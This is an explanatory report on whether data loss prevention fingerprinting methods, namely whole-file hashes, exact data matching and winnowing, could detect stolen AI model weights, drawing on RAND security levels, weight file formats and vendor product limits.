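# Can exact-match and structured fingerprinting detect stolen AI model weights?

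## What a weight file is and where a copy could be noticed

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding with a very large set of numbers called weights, which are set during training. The architecture is the plan of operations that uses the weights, and the two together make up the model. Many developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, keep the weights secret because anyone with a copy can run the model.

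Data loss prevention (DLP) software is an established tool against this kind of loss. It inspects files and network traffic, and it warns or blocks when it detects data that the organisation has registered as protected, typically contracts, customer records or source code. Much of this detection uses fingerprints, which are short values that the software computes from the protected data in advance and then looks for elsewhere. An exact-match fingerprint can represent a whole file, while a structured fingerprint represents the individual cells of a database table. Both methods predate today's AI models, and whether they would detect a stolen copy of the weights depends on what a weight file contains and how much of it the software can inspect.

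### Why the weights need guarding

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American policy research organisation RAND (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including senior security staff at frontier AI companies. RAND's argument for concentrating on weights is mostly economic. The weights are the product of the developer's computing power, training data and research, and RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but still needs the architecture, which might be inferred from the structure of the weights, and the computing power to run the model, which RAND then put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, pointed out that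 a thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release.

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, that is, distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. They run from unpatched software and guessed passwords to bribed employees and a military takeover of the building, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them somewhere. RAND then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system can probably withstand:

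- SL1: amateurs, including hobbyist hackers.
- SL2: professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4: most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5: most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

As early as SL2, RAND's scheme requires an organisation either to prevent copies that break its storage rules or to search its network for them regularly. Software that recognises a weight file is one obvious way to run such a search. But RAND's threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders, even though RAND counts them among the biggest risks at that level. From SL3 upward, the emphasis moves to making copies hard to create, and even authorised staff lose direct read access and work through restricted interfaces. Searching for copies is therefore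 a fairly basic control in this scheme, useful against carelessness and middling attackers.

It is still relevant, since many developers seem to have been at about this stage recently. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some well below that. This was a personal estimate, as the labs publish no such figures. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that builders can now use proven technology to put up SL5 facilities for running trained models. These facilities need limited connectivity, fixed software and tight physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for everybody.

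Unlike many other AI secrets, weights are stored in files, which gives a defender something definite to fingerprint. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND framework to the methods and know-how behind AI progress, and notes that such insights seldom exist as a single digital artifact. Some can be conveyed in a short conversation.

### Inside the file

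A model's weights are stored in named arrays called tensors. One tensor might hold the attention matrix of one layer (attention is how a language model relates the words of a text to each other). An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix contains about 67 million weights.

Each weight occupies a fixed number of bits. A common choice is BF16, a 16-bit format with 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. If s, e and m are the whole numbers that these three fields spell out, an ordinary BF16 value is

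(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/128).

BF16's exponent gives it a very wide range, but its seven mantissa bits give it low precision. For example, it cannot represent 0.1 exactly. The nearest available value is 0.10009765625, and the next one down is 0.099609375.

Safetensors, the first of our two example formats, came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. PyTorch's *Safetensors* reports that the company contributed it to the Linux Foundation in March 2026. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* specifies a simple layout. The first 8 bytes give the length of a header, which follows as readable text and lists each tensor's name, number format, shape and data position. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves, packed without gaps.

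Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows a header entry from GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The tensor's name is "h.10.ln_1.weight", its format is F32 (32 bits, or 4 bytes, per number), its shape is 768, and its data run from byte 223,154,176 to byte 223,157,248 of the numerical part of the file. The difference is 3,072 bytes, which is 768 numbers at 4 bytes each. A program can get this information without reading the weights by fetching the first 8 bytes, which give the header's length, and then fetching the header.

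A scanner could use the same shortcut to detect that a file holds a model of a certain architecture, but not to identify whose model it is. Two developers who train the same architecture on different data can produce files with identical headers that differ only in their weight values.

The other format, GGUF, belongs to ggml, a software library for running models. Under its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, a file opens with the four letters "GGUF", a version number and two counts, followed by descriptive entries, the list of tensors and then the numbers. Developers normally train a model in another framework and convert it to GGUF afterwards, so one model can exist as two files with different bytes even if nobody meant to alter it. According to the specification, the numbers in a GGUF file may also differ from the original because of optimisations for running the model. Large models are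 often split into several files, called shards, with names ending in something like "00003-of-00009", so a frontier model's weights are usually a folder of files.

A weight file's size is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes. One trillion weights in BF16 take 2 bytes each, or 2 terabytes (TB) in total. At 4 bits each, they take 0.5 TB, plus a little for the scaling factors that 4-bit formats need. If every 32 weights share one 16-bit factor, the average rises to 4.5 bits per weight and the total to 0.56 TB. Published models have sizes consistent with this calculation. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion BF16 weights, takes about 352 gigabytes (GB). The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has released two models of about a trillion weights each. Willison, in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, gives their sizes as 1.03 TB for Kimi K2 and 594 GB for the later, 4-bit Kimi K2 Thinking.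 The 594 GB file averages a little under 5 bits per weight.

The header is a negligible part of all these files. Safetensors caps it at 100 megabytes, which is 0.005 percent of a 2 TB file, so nearly all the data a fingerprint could cover is numbers. Defenders should not count on the larger size. RAND advises security teams to assume 4 bits per weight in their calculations, even when their own files use more, because models still perform decently at 4 bits.

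### Ordinary changes to the numbers

The fingerprints in DLP software are mostly hashes. A hash function takes data of any length and returns a short value of fixed length, which is 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same data always give the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a hash that looks unrelated to the first. Hashes are convenient for guarding secrets because the scanner can store 32 bytes instead of a 2 TB file, and nobody can rebuild the file from them. However, comparing hashes can't show that two files are nearly the same. Engineers often change the numbers in a weight file, and even a slight change means the copy's hash will no longer match.

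Quantisation saves memory and time by storing each weight with fewer bits, usually as a small integer that the software multiplies by a shared scale when it runs the model. NVIDIA's model page *mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* states that the 8-bit and 4-bit versions run on a single server node, while the BF16 version needs several. Some developers publish only a quantised version. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K2 Thinking* describes the 4-bit format as native to the model and says it speeds up responses and reduces memory use. DeepLearning.AI's article *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* reports that the format roughly doubles output speed, and that Moonshot simulated low-precision arithmetic during fine-tuning while keeping the weights in full precision. The owner of such a model therefore has at least two sets of numbers to fingerprint, the full-precision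 weights and the quantised ones.

Pruning sets weights to zero, or removes whole rows, columns or layers. Many weights contribute little to the output, so pruning them can make a model smaller, faster and cheaper to run, at some loss of quality.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, which changes some or all of its weights. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, add safety behaviour, or adapt a model to medicine or law. RAND's list of environments that need protection includes fine-tuning by a company's own researchers and by customers through an online interface. The GGUF specification includes standard fields for a fine-tune's purpose and for the name of the person who quantised the model.

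Engineers at an AI company routinely quantise, prune and fine-tune models, so an alert that fired on every such change would go off all day, mostly over legitimate work. Modifying a model is no evidence of theft. The defender wants to know whether a modified file descends from protected weights and whether it is somewhere it should not be.

### Three places to look

A scanner can inspect a weight file most fully in storage or on a workstation, where, with the right permissions, it can open the file, read the header and go through every number. Reading 2 TB at 2 GB per second takes about 17 minutes, so time is hardly an obstacle. Encryption is more of an obstacle, because RAND's SL2 requires it for stored weights. The scanner therefore needs the keys or has to run where the file is already decrypted. SL2 allows weights only on servers, so any match on a staff laptop is a violation, though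 Thiergart noted in 2025 that researchers' laptops still sometimes held weights.

Giving a scanner this view is risky because an attacker could reach the weights through any software that can read them. At SL3, RAND bars third-party services from the weights altogether and wants as little outside code near them as possible. A commercial DLP product that must read the originals to build its index would break that rule. The owner's code could instead compute the hashes and give the product only those.

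A scanner at the network boundary, where traffic leaves the organisation, examines data in motion. If the transfer is unencrypted, the scanner can reassemble the stream and examine it much as it would a file. If the transfer is encrypted and the scanner has no key, it can detect the volume, timing and destination of the traffic but cannot read the weights. Owners routinely encrypt legitimate transfers of weights, so an unreadable stream is not suspicious in itself. Weights can also leave by several routes. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes the main network, the separate network that administrators use to manage machines, and covert channels. It adds that the size of the files makes a covert transfer harder, which is a reason to monitor and limit outgoing volume whether or not the content is readable.

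The last place a copy could be noticed is the outside world, after the theft. If the stolen weights turn up as a file, the owner can download it and compare it with the original, using methods far too slow for live traffic. If the thief keeps the file and only offers the model as a service, the owner sees only the model's answers and perhaps the probabilities it assigns to words. In either case, a match comes too late to stop the copy but can still show where the model came from.

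RAND counts one certain public case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and arguably a second. The first was a Meta language model in 2023, and the second was a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither is an example of DLP matching catching stolen weights before they leaked, so neither can be used to judge how well the method works in practice.

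## Matching a whole file by its hash

The simplest fingerprint is a hash of an entire file. In whole-file matching, the software stores the hash H(P) of each protected file P. It treats any other file F as a copy and raises an alert if H(F) = H(P).

### From index to alert

Fortinet's *DLP fingerprinting* describes the procedure on FortiGate, the company's firewall. The administrator gives the firewall a login to a file server that holds the protected files. The firewall computes a checksum for each file, a short value that serves the same purpose as a hash, and stores it in a database. It then computes a checksum for every file it detects in network traffic and looks it up in the database. When it finds a match, it can log the transfer, block it or quarantine the IP address. In Fortinet's example, someone tries to download a 20-byte text file from the protected server with Chrome. The firewall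 blocks the download and logs the time, the file name, both network addresses and the sensitivity level that the administrator chose for the protected files, "Critical".

This routine would need some changes for weight files. A developer saves new versions of a model throughout training, and each version needs its own entry in the index. FortiGate can store a fingerprint for each revision of a file, so the owner mainly has to keep the index up to date. The login is a bigger problem because it would break RAND's SL3 rule against third-party access. The owner would therefore need a product that accepts precomputed hashes.

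Broadcom's Symantec Data Loss Prevention applies a stricter test. Broadcom's *What is the difference between 100% match and 'matched exactly with IDM* defines an exact match as one where the MD5 digest (a 128-bit hash), file length and file type all agree with those of an indexed file. The product can also match a document's complete or partial text, but only in text-based files, so an exact match is the only option for a binary file, such as one full of weights. Similarly, *About Enhanced Index Document Matching (IDM) Fingerprints*, from the vendor Skyhigh Security, explains that files with no text to extract, such as images, get only an exact digest match.

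### Why one bit breaks the match

SHA-256 divides a file into 64-byte blocks b₁, b₂, …, bₙ, the last of which it pads out and marks with the file's length. It works through the blocks in order and keeps a running value of 256 bits:

h₀ = a fixed starting value

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, bᵢ)

H(F) = hₙ

The function f mixes each block into the running value, and changing one bit of the block flips about half the bits of the result. Every later step starts from that altered value, so the final hash also differs in about 128 of its 256 bits. A change in any of the roughly 31 billion blocks of a 2 TB file has this effect. MD5 works the same way with a 128-bit running value.

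For example, the two BF16 values closest to 0.1 differ only in the last mantissa bit. Changing one weight in a trillion from one value to the other would almost certainly make no noticeable difference to the model's answers, but it would completely change the file's hash.

The same mixing makes accidental matches extremely unlikely. The hash of an unrelated file is as good as random, so the chance that it equals a particular 128-bit hash in the index is 1 in 2¹²⁸, or about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. If the owner indexes 1,000 files and scans a billion others, the expected number of accidental matches is

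1,000 × 1,000,000,000 / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

With SHA-256, the chance of an accidental match is about 10⁻⁶⁵. Cryptographers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, which makes MD5 unsafe for digital signatures. This matters little here, because an attacker would have to construct both the indexed file and the file that matches it, and would gain only a false alarm.

A hash match is very strong evidence that two files are identical, but not that one was stolen. An authorised backup has the same hash as a stolen copy, so the alert rule must also account for where the file is and who put it there.

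### Limits on file size

A hash function can process a 2 TB file with very little memory, since it keeps only the running value and the current block. But DLP products are designed mainly for documents, and most can only handle much smaller files.

Broadcom's *Issues with Symantec Data Loss Prevention endpoint IDM exact matching* gives a default file size limit of 30,000,000 bytes (30 MB) for endpoints, the staff computers that run its agent software. That is enough for 15 million BF16 weights, but a single 8,192 by 8,192 matrix takes 134 MB. The agent ignores any file over the limit and never sends it for detection, according to Broadcom's *Maximum Size for File Processing in DLP*. Broadcom is less clear about its servers. According to the same article, they either ignore an oversized file or scan only its first 30 MB, depending on which of two settings applies. But Broadcom's *How DLP handles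 large files using IDM* describes an exact match on the rest of the file as well.

Such a failure can easily go unnoticed. Broadcom's *Large files detection for IDM on Endpoint Agent* describes a case in which an administrator indexes large files, tests the system with the same files and gets no alert. The fix is to raise the limits on the agent, the indexing program and the detection server together, then rebuild the index. Anyone who relies on such a product to detect weights should first test it with a real weight file.

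Administrators can raise most of these limits, but not by enough. The table gives the highest sizes from two Broadcom documents. *Guidelines for tuning Symantec Data Loss Prevention to scan large files* lists the sizes the company has tested, and *What is minimum or maximum Size for File for DLP CDS servers* covers its cloud service.

| Where Broadcom's software inspects files | Default limit | Highest limit |
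|---|---|---|
| Staff computers | 30 MB | 150 MB |
| Web traffic | 30 MB | 100 MB |
| Email | 30 MB | 150 MB |
| File storage | 30 MB | 2 GB |
| Email, through the cloud service | 30 MB | 70 MB, on request |
| Web traffic, through the cloud service | 30 MB | 30 MB |

Hugging Face's software saves large models in shards of up to 5 GB by default, so a typical shard exceeds every size limit in the table. An owner could split a 2 TB model into a thousand 2 GB files so that the storage scan would work, but only on copies split the same way.

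*DLP Supported File Formats and Size Limits* (2025), from another vendor, Forcepoint, lists no size limit for several kinds of inspection, including scans of stored files and endpoint checks on email and browser uploads. Above 100 MB, however, these inspections check only the file's name, its size and a fingerprint of its first and last 5 MB. Forcepoint's network products have hard limits between 10 and 100 MB.

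For a 5 GB shard, the two 5 MB samples make up 0.2 percent of the data. Forcepoint probably samples for speed, since it allows at most 300 seconds to analyse an item, and reading 2 TB in that time would require a speed of almost 7 GB per second. The samples are enough to recognise an unmodified copy. They also tolerate slightly more change than a full hash, because a change confined to the middle of the file alters neither sample. This tolerance is of limited use in practice, because the header is in the first 5 MB and fine-tuning often changes weights throughout the model.

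Some vendors let customers decide what happens to files that are too big to scan. Cisco advises customers of its Umbrella service to block uploads above 50 MB, which its DLP system cannot scan. Palo Alto Networks' *Maximum Message Size Settings for Email DLP* describes email scanning up to 150 MB, with a configurable action for anything larger. For weights, blocking files above a size limit may well be more useful than the fingerprint itself, because it works whether or not someone has modified the file. It also stops legitimate large transfers, which are common at an AI company, so the owner would need a list of approved destinations.

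### Three copies of the same weights

Suppose the owner has a scanner without these limits and has indexed every shard of a model. Three copies turn up, all containing exactly the original weights.

In an untouched copy of the folder, every shard matches, even if it has been renamed, because the hash covers only the file's contents. A partial copy also triggers an alert, since each shard has its own entry in the index.

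In another copy, someone has edited the metadata, the descriptive text stored with the weights. The model is the same, but the file's hash is different. Engineers run into this often enough that llama.cpp, a widely used program for running GGUF models, includes a tool that hashes the weights separately. According to *llama-gguf-hash*, ordinary tools such as sha256sum check the entire file, so they are a poor way to confirm that the weights are intact after a metadata update.

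The metadata can change without anyone editing it. In *Metadata written in random order*, safetensors user karl3wm reports saving the same 16 metadata entries twice with version 0.5.3 of the library and finding them in a different order each time. The change in order gives the two files different hashes. If a file has more than one metadata entry, loading the model and saving it again may therefore be enough to lose the match. Office documents can have a similar problem. *Prepare the IDM (Enhanced) Fingerprint File*, from the DLP vendor Skyhigh Security, warns that whole-file matching misses some Microsoft files stored on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, because SharePoint changes their metadata on upload.

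The last copy contains the same weights divided into different files. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the company's model library automatically splits any model above 10 GB and lets the user choose the maximum shard size. The current default is 5 GB, while an older version of the documentation describes shards of up to 10 GB. Two engineers with different versions of the library could therefore save the same model as two different sets of files. Each new shard contains a different selection of tensors and a different header, so in general none of them matches the index. The owner can also index the shards produced by common size settings, but there are too many possible settings to index them all.

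### How common untouched copies are

No public figures show how often stolen weights are left unmodified. The nearest evidence concerns open models, which people may copy freely. In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) studied how much storage Hugging Face could save on its public models. They computed a cryptographic hash for each of 5,688,779 model files and found that 1,182,818, or 21 percent, were exact duplicates. A third of all repositories (the folders in which users publish models) contained at least one duplicate. One common reason was that users had re-uploaded popular models, such as Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, unchanged.

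Untouched copies are much rarer when measured in bytes. The duplicates took up 0.97 of 11.89 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 TB), or 8.2 percent. The average duplicate was therefore about 0.8 GB, against 2.1 GB for all files, so the larger files, which are the closest to frontier weights, were less likely to be exact copies. Modified models are far more common. Of the language models whose origin Wang and colleagues could identify, more than 99 percent were fine-tuned versions of another model, and a whole-file hash does not link a fine-tuned file to its original.

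The census shows that unmodified copying is common among people with no reason to disguise it, and whole-file matching can catch them. A thief might have a reason to disguise the copy, but a thief in a hurry may take the files as they are and modify them later, somewhere the owner cannot scan.

### Inventory and careless copying

The method works well for keeping track of one's own files. Model-sharing sites already use it this way. Civitai's *model versions* lists a SHA-256 hash and several others for an image-generation model of nearly 7 GB, so anyone who downloads the file can check that it is the right one. An AI company could record the hash of every shard when it saves a model, then use the list for the regular searches that RAND's SL2 allows as an alternative to preventing copies.

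Such a search only has to read and hash the few files whose length appears in the index, because files of different lengths cannot be identical. The scanner can get a file's length from the storage system without opening the file, so frequent searches are practical even across many petabytes.

These searches should find forgotten backups, test servers that nobody cleared, and shards that a researcher copied to an external drive for convenience. They will miss some careless copies, though. A 2 TB model does not fit on most laptops, so a researcher might first quantise it to 0.5 TB, with no intent to conceal it, and none of the resulting files would match the index.

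## Matching records and passages: structured and partial fingerprints

A whole-file hash stops matching if any part of the file changes. DLP products also offer two methods that look for smaller pieces of protected data. Exact data matching (EDM) detects records from a table, such as a customer's name and account number in an email. Partial document matching detects passages of a document, such as two paragraphs of a contract pasted into a new file. Vendors built both for text, and neither works on weight files today. Some of the obstacles are product limits that a vendor could remove, but others come from the methods themselves.

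### Exact data matching

Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* explains the method with a customer table like this one:

| Social security number | First name | Last name | Date of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 987-65-4321 | Tom | Reed | 03-14-1962 |
| 987-65-4325 | Ana | Keller | 09-30-1975 |

The software first builds an index of the table. It normalises each cell by removing differences in form that do not affect the meaning. According to Skyhigh Security's *About Exact Data Match (EDM) Fingerprints*, "DATA" and "data" count as the same word. Palo Alto Networks' *Supported EDM Data Set Formats* lists 456-12-7890, 456 12 7890 and 456.12.7890 as forms of one social security number.

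The software then combines each cell with a salt, which is a random value, and hashes the result. Because of the salt, the hashes differ from those in any list that an outsider might have computed beforehand. If N is the normalising step and H is the hash function, the index entry for row r and column c is

I(r, c) = H(salt, N(cell in row r, column c)).

Microsoft advises customers to hash the table on one computer and upload the hashes from another, so that the readable table is never on a computer with an internet connection.

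Suppose an employee now sends an email containing "Ana Keller, 987 65 4325". The administrator has chosen the social security number column as the primary field, so the scanner first looks for anything in the email with the pattern of such a number. It normalises and hashes what it finds, then looks up the hash. The number matches the second row, so the scanner hashes the nearby words and compares them with the other cells of that row. "Ana" and "Keller" both match, which triggers an alert. The same number next to "Tom Reed" would not trigger an alert, because those names belong to a different row.

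Products differ in how near the other fields must be. The example in Palo Alto Networks' *Exact Data Matching (EDM)* requires a surname and a bank account number to appear within 100 characters of each other. Skyhigh Security lets the administrator set a distance of up to 40 words.

The extra fields are there to prevent false alarms. A table of 100 million social security numbers covers a tenth of all nine-digit numbers, so an unrelated nine-digit order number could match one time in ten. If the rule also requires the right date of birth, and unrelated dates are spread evenly over a century, the chance falls to about 1 in 365,000. Even two fields can be too few when both are numbers. Skyhigh Security describes an administrator who gets false alarms from spreadsheets full of numbers because they happen to contain an account number and a customer number from the same row. The product lets the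 administrator exempt that pair. A weight file is almost entirely numbers, so this problem would be far worse there.

### Partial document matching

For documents without rows or columns, such as contracts, DLP products match the wording. Cisco explains that its software fingerprints the text inside a document rather than the file, so it can still recognise sentences copied into a new file.

*Data loss prevention via indexed document matching* (Paul, Bhallamudi and colleagues, 2022), a patent held by the security company Zscaler, describes one version of the procedure. The system first compares a hash of the whole file with the index. If there is no match, it extracts the text, divides it into chunks of varying length and hashes each chunk. It then scores the file by the number of chunk hashes that match an indexed document, and a score above the customer's threshold triggers an action.

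Another approach uses overlapping passages called k-grams, which are all the runs of k consecutive characters in a text. There are almost as many k-grams as characters, so an index of all their hashes would be larger than the text. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003), in *Winnowing*, introduced a way to keep only some of them:

1. Remove spaces, punctuation and capitals from the text.
2. Hash every k-gram.
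3. Look at each window of w consecutive hashes and select the smallest. If two are equally small, select the one further right.
4. Store each selected hash once, with its position.

Take the text "Pay Ana, pay Ana now", with k = 4 and w = 3. Normalising it gives "payananow" preceded by another "payana", or "payanapayananow", which has twelve 4-grams: "paya", "ayan", "yana" and so on. Suppose their hashes are

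62, 35, 18, 71, 44, 90, 62, 35, 18, 27, 53, 80.

The first window is (62, 35, 18), so the algorithm keeps 18. The next two windows contain the same 18 and add nothing. The fourth, (71, 44, 90), adds 44. By the end, the algorithm has kept five of the twelve hashes: 18, 44, 35, 18 and 27.

Any other text that contains "pay Ana" also produces the window (62, 35, 18), so the algorithm keeps 18 again and the two texts match. In general, winnowing detects every shared passage of at least w + k − 1 characters, which is six in this example. A passage that long contains a full window of hashes, and the smallest hash in a window is the same wherever the window occurs. Simpler selection rules lack this guarantee. If the software kept every hundredth hash, for instance, one extra letter at the start of a copy would shift all the positions, and the software would miss every match.

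On random data, winnowing keeps about 2/(w + 1) of the hashes. Schleimer and colleagues tested it on 500,000 web pages with a window of 100 and kept 38.5 million of 1.94 billion hashes, or 1.99 percent, against a predicted 1.98 percent. They also needed a fast way to hash every position, and used a rolling hash, which treats the k-gram c₁…cₖ as a number with k digits in some base b. The hash R of the next k-gram then follows from the previous one:

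R(c₂…cₖ₊₁) = (R(c₁…cₖ) − c₁bᵏ⁻¹) × b + cₖ₊₁.

Updating the hash from one k-gram to the next takes the same few operations however long the k-gram is. In tests, computing each hash from scratch made fingerprinting more than four times slower.

To decide when to raise an alert, the scanner can use a simple score: the share of a protected document's fingerprints that also occur in the outgoing text. DLP vendors let customers set the minimum share that triggers an alert. Cisco offers 20, 60 or 80 percent, and Microsoft allows anything from 30 to 90 percent. A lower minimum catches more partial copies but causes more false alarms.

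### Weights are not text

Both methods need text, and the only text in a weight file is the header and its metadata, which can be identical in two unrelated models. The rest is packed numbers, and Broadcom applies only exact matching to those. The source table for Microsoft's EDM must also be a text file, with columns separated by commas, tabs or vertical bars.

An owner could write the weights out as text, for example as four hexadecimal characters per BF16 weight, and index the text. But the scanner would have to convert outgoing weight files in exactly the same way, and none of these vendors documents such a feature. Decimal notation would be even less reliable, because Palo Alto Networks requires numbers to match exactly. 0.10009765625 would not match 0.1001, even if both stood for the same weight.

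The size limits would also leave out nearly all of the model. Microsoft's document fingerprinting does not detect content in files above 4 MB. Each fingerprint can cover up to 204,800 characters, and a customer can create about 100 fingerprints. In hexadecimal, that is enough for 5.1 million weights, or 8 percent of a single 8,192 by 8,192 matrix. Cisco allows 1 GB of indexed text per organisation, enough for 250 million weights. Broadcom's *EDM detection does not detect content at the end of a file* explains that EDM reads only the first 30,000 words or similar units of a file by default. If each weight counted as a word, the scanner would stop after the first 60 KB of a 2 TB model.

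These are all limits of current products. A scanner that could read safetensors and GGUF files could find where each tensor begins and treat every weight as one letter of a very long text. MOSS, the plagiarism detection service from Schleimer and colleagues, works similarly. It uses a separate program for each file format to convert documents into a standard form, and runs the fingerprinting software only on the result.

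### How many weights make a record

Individual weights are not distinctive, which is a harder problem because EDM relies on values that few other records share. Broadcom's *EDM tuning and the commonality threshold* states that a match must include at least one uncommon term, and recommends setting the cut-off for uncommon terms at no more than 100 appearances in the index. Trellix, another DLP vendor, likewise advises customers in *Exact data matching* to leave common values out of the table.

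BF16 has only 65,536 bit patterns, so in a model with a trillion weights each pattern appears about 15 million times on average, and the common ones appear far more often. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *ZipServ* that seven of the 256 possible exponents covered over 95 percent of the weights in models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. With two signs and 128 mantissas for each exponent, those weights use only 1,792 patterns. Other BF16 models use largely the same patterns, so finding one in a file doesn't show which model the file came from.

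Requiring two or three neighbouring weights to match as well, as EDM does with names and dates, would not help much either. Suppose a table has 100 million rows with one weight in each column, and the weights are spread evenly over 2,000 values. A weight from an unrelated model matches the primary field of about 50,000 rows. If the scanner looks for the other fields among the 40 nearest weights, about 1,000 of those rows also match on a second field and 20 on a third. Broadcom's *How Do I Improve Accuracy for Large EDMs?* recommends matching on at least three columns, but here that would produce about 20 false matches for every weight scanned. Real weights are less evenly spread, which makes accidental matches more common.

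A longer run of weights in a fixed order works much better. The length it needs depends on how unpredictable each weight is, which is measurable as entropy. If the value x occurs with probability p(x), the entropy in bits is

E = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A BF16 weight could have up to 16 bits, but measured values are lower. Most of the measurements come from research on lossless compression, since entropy limits how small a file can get without losing information.

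In *ZipNN*, Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues (2024) compressed a range of models and found that nearly all the savings came from the exponent. Only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents appeared in the language models they examined. The sign and mantissa hardly compressed, so they contribute almost their full 8 bits of entropy. Fan and colleagues measured 2.57 to 2.74 bits for the exponent, which brings the total to about 10.6 bits per weight. *ENEC* (2026) reports almost the same for DeepSeek's weights, with 2.58 bits for the exponent and 7.97 for the sign and mantissa together. In *NeuralZip*, Bravo, Horváth and colleagues (2026) found somewhat higher exponent entropies of 2.69 to 3.35 bits, for a total of 10.7 to 11.3.

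If neighbouring weights are independent, their entropies add up, and a run of 16 has about 170 bits. Letters in text are not independent, because a "q" makes a "u" very likely. Hershcovitch and colleagues tested weights for such patterns by shuffling them at random and compressing the exponents again. The compression ratio changed by at most 0.05 percent, so the original order contained almost no exploitable structure. Bravo and colleagues did find some structure, as treating four neighbouring exponents as a unit lowered the entropy by between 0.016 and 0.429 bits per exponent, depending on the model. Even the largest reduction takes only 7 bits off a run of 16.

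Accidental matches are also slightly more likely than the entropy suggests, because common values coincide more often than rare ones. A round figure of 10 bits per weight roughly allows for both effects. The expected number of accidental matches for runs of n weights is then

(positions scanned × runs in the index) / 2¹⁰ⁿ.

Cutting a trillion weights into runs of 16 gives 62.5 billion runs. The table shows what happens when a scanner compares an index of that size with an unrelated trillion-weight model.

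| Weights in each run | Approximate bits | Expected accidental matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 4 | 40 | 57 billion |
| 8 | 80 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 160 | 4 × 10⁻²⁶ |

Eight weights are just about enough for a usable record, and 16 leave a very wide margin. The record can be a run of 16 consecutive BF16 values, or 32 bytes, which the software hashes as one unit. The run could also fit into existing EDM tables as 16 separate columns, since Broadcom's *Maximum Number of Columns for an EDM* gives the limit as 32. Putting the whole run in one cell would be better, because EDM's proximity rule does not check the order of the fields.

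### Runs that identify nothing

The calculation assumes typical weights, but pruning can leave long stretches of zeros, and 16 zeros in one model look the same as 16 zeros in any other. Schleimer and colleagues had a similar problem with web pages of sensor readings that were mostly zeros. Every window held a row of equal hashes, so their rule of selecting the rightmost one led to a new selection at almost every step. They changed the rule to keep the previous selection where possible, which reduced the number of selected hashes to about one per window. That saves space, but the remaining fingerprints still can't show which model the zeros came from. An owner should leave out any run that contains only a few different values or appears repeatedly in the model.

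Rounding can also reduce entropy. Hershcovitch and colleagues call a model "clean" if rounding after training has left many of the bits in its weights at zero. Some very popular models, including RoBERTa, are clean, and a few compress by as much as 55 percent. A 32-bit weight compressed that much still holds about 14 bits of information, so a run of 16 weights would normally remain distinctive. Four-bit weights have even less entropy, at most 4 bits each, so a run needs at least 40 of them to reach 160 bits. The owner of a model with both BF16 and 4-bit versions would have to choose a run length for each.

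If a company built its model on an open one, some distinctive runs may also appear in the public original, and an employee who downloads that original would then trigger an alert. Plagiarism checkers face the same problem with code that a teacher hands out to the whole class. MOSS, one such checker, fingerprints the shared code separately and ignores any match with it. The company could do the same with public models.

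### Fitting a model into the index

EDM products can hold only a small part of a frontier model. Microsoft allows up to 100 million rows, which is 0.16 percent of the 62.5 billion runs in a trillion-weight model. Palo Alto Networks allows 120 million cells per dataset, or 1 billion on request. Skyhigh Security has the largest of these limits, 6 billion cells, which would cover just under 10 percent of the model at one run per cell.

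The owner does not need to index every run, though. Winnowing was designed to avoid that and works on weights as well as letters. With k = 16 and a window of 1,999, it would keep about one hash in a thousand, or a billion for the whole model. At 16 bytes each, these would take up 16 GB, which fits in an ordinary server's memory. The index would still detect any unchanged stretch of 2,014 weights or more, and a single 8,192 by 8,192 matrix would have about 67,000 fingerprints. Comparing the full index with that of an unrelated model of the same size would produce around 3 × 10⁻²¹ accidental matches on average.

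Such an index would detect copies with edited metadata or different shards, which whole-file matching misses, because those changes leave the weights in each tensor in the same order. The main drawback is the amount of computation. EDM hashes only text with the right pattern, such as nine digits, but an indexed run could start at any position in a weight file. The scanner would therefore have to compute a rolling hash at every position, though it would need a slower, salted hash only for the runs that winnowing selects.

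The salted hash matters because the index could leak the model. If each entry covered a single weight, anyone who obtained the index and the salt could recover each weight by trying all 65,536 patterns. A run with 160 bits of entropy has far too many possibilities to try. Heavily overlapping runs would make guessing feasible again, since someone who knew 15 weights of a run could guess the sixteenth, then move along by one and repeat. Winnowing largely avoids this by keeping runs about a thousand positions apart.

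The alert rule would have to change too. A percentage threshold makes sense for documents, which often share a few stock phrases. But a copy of the weights that retained 1 percent of the fingerprints would produce 10 million matches, which is overwhelming evidence of a common origin. Microsoft's lowest threshold, 30 percent, would miss it. A fixed number of matches would be a better trigger, once the owner had removed zeros and public weights from the index.

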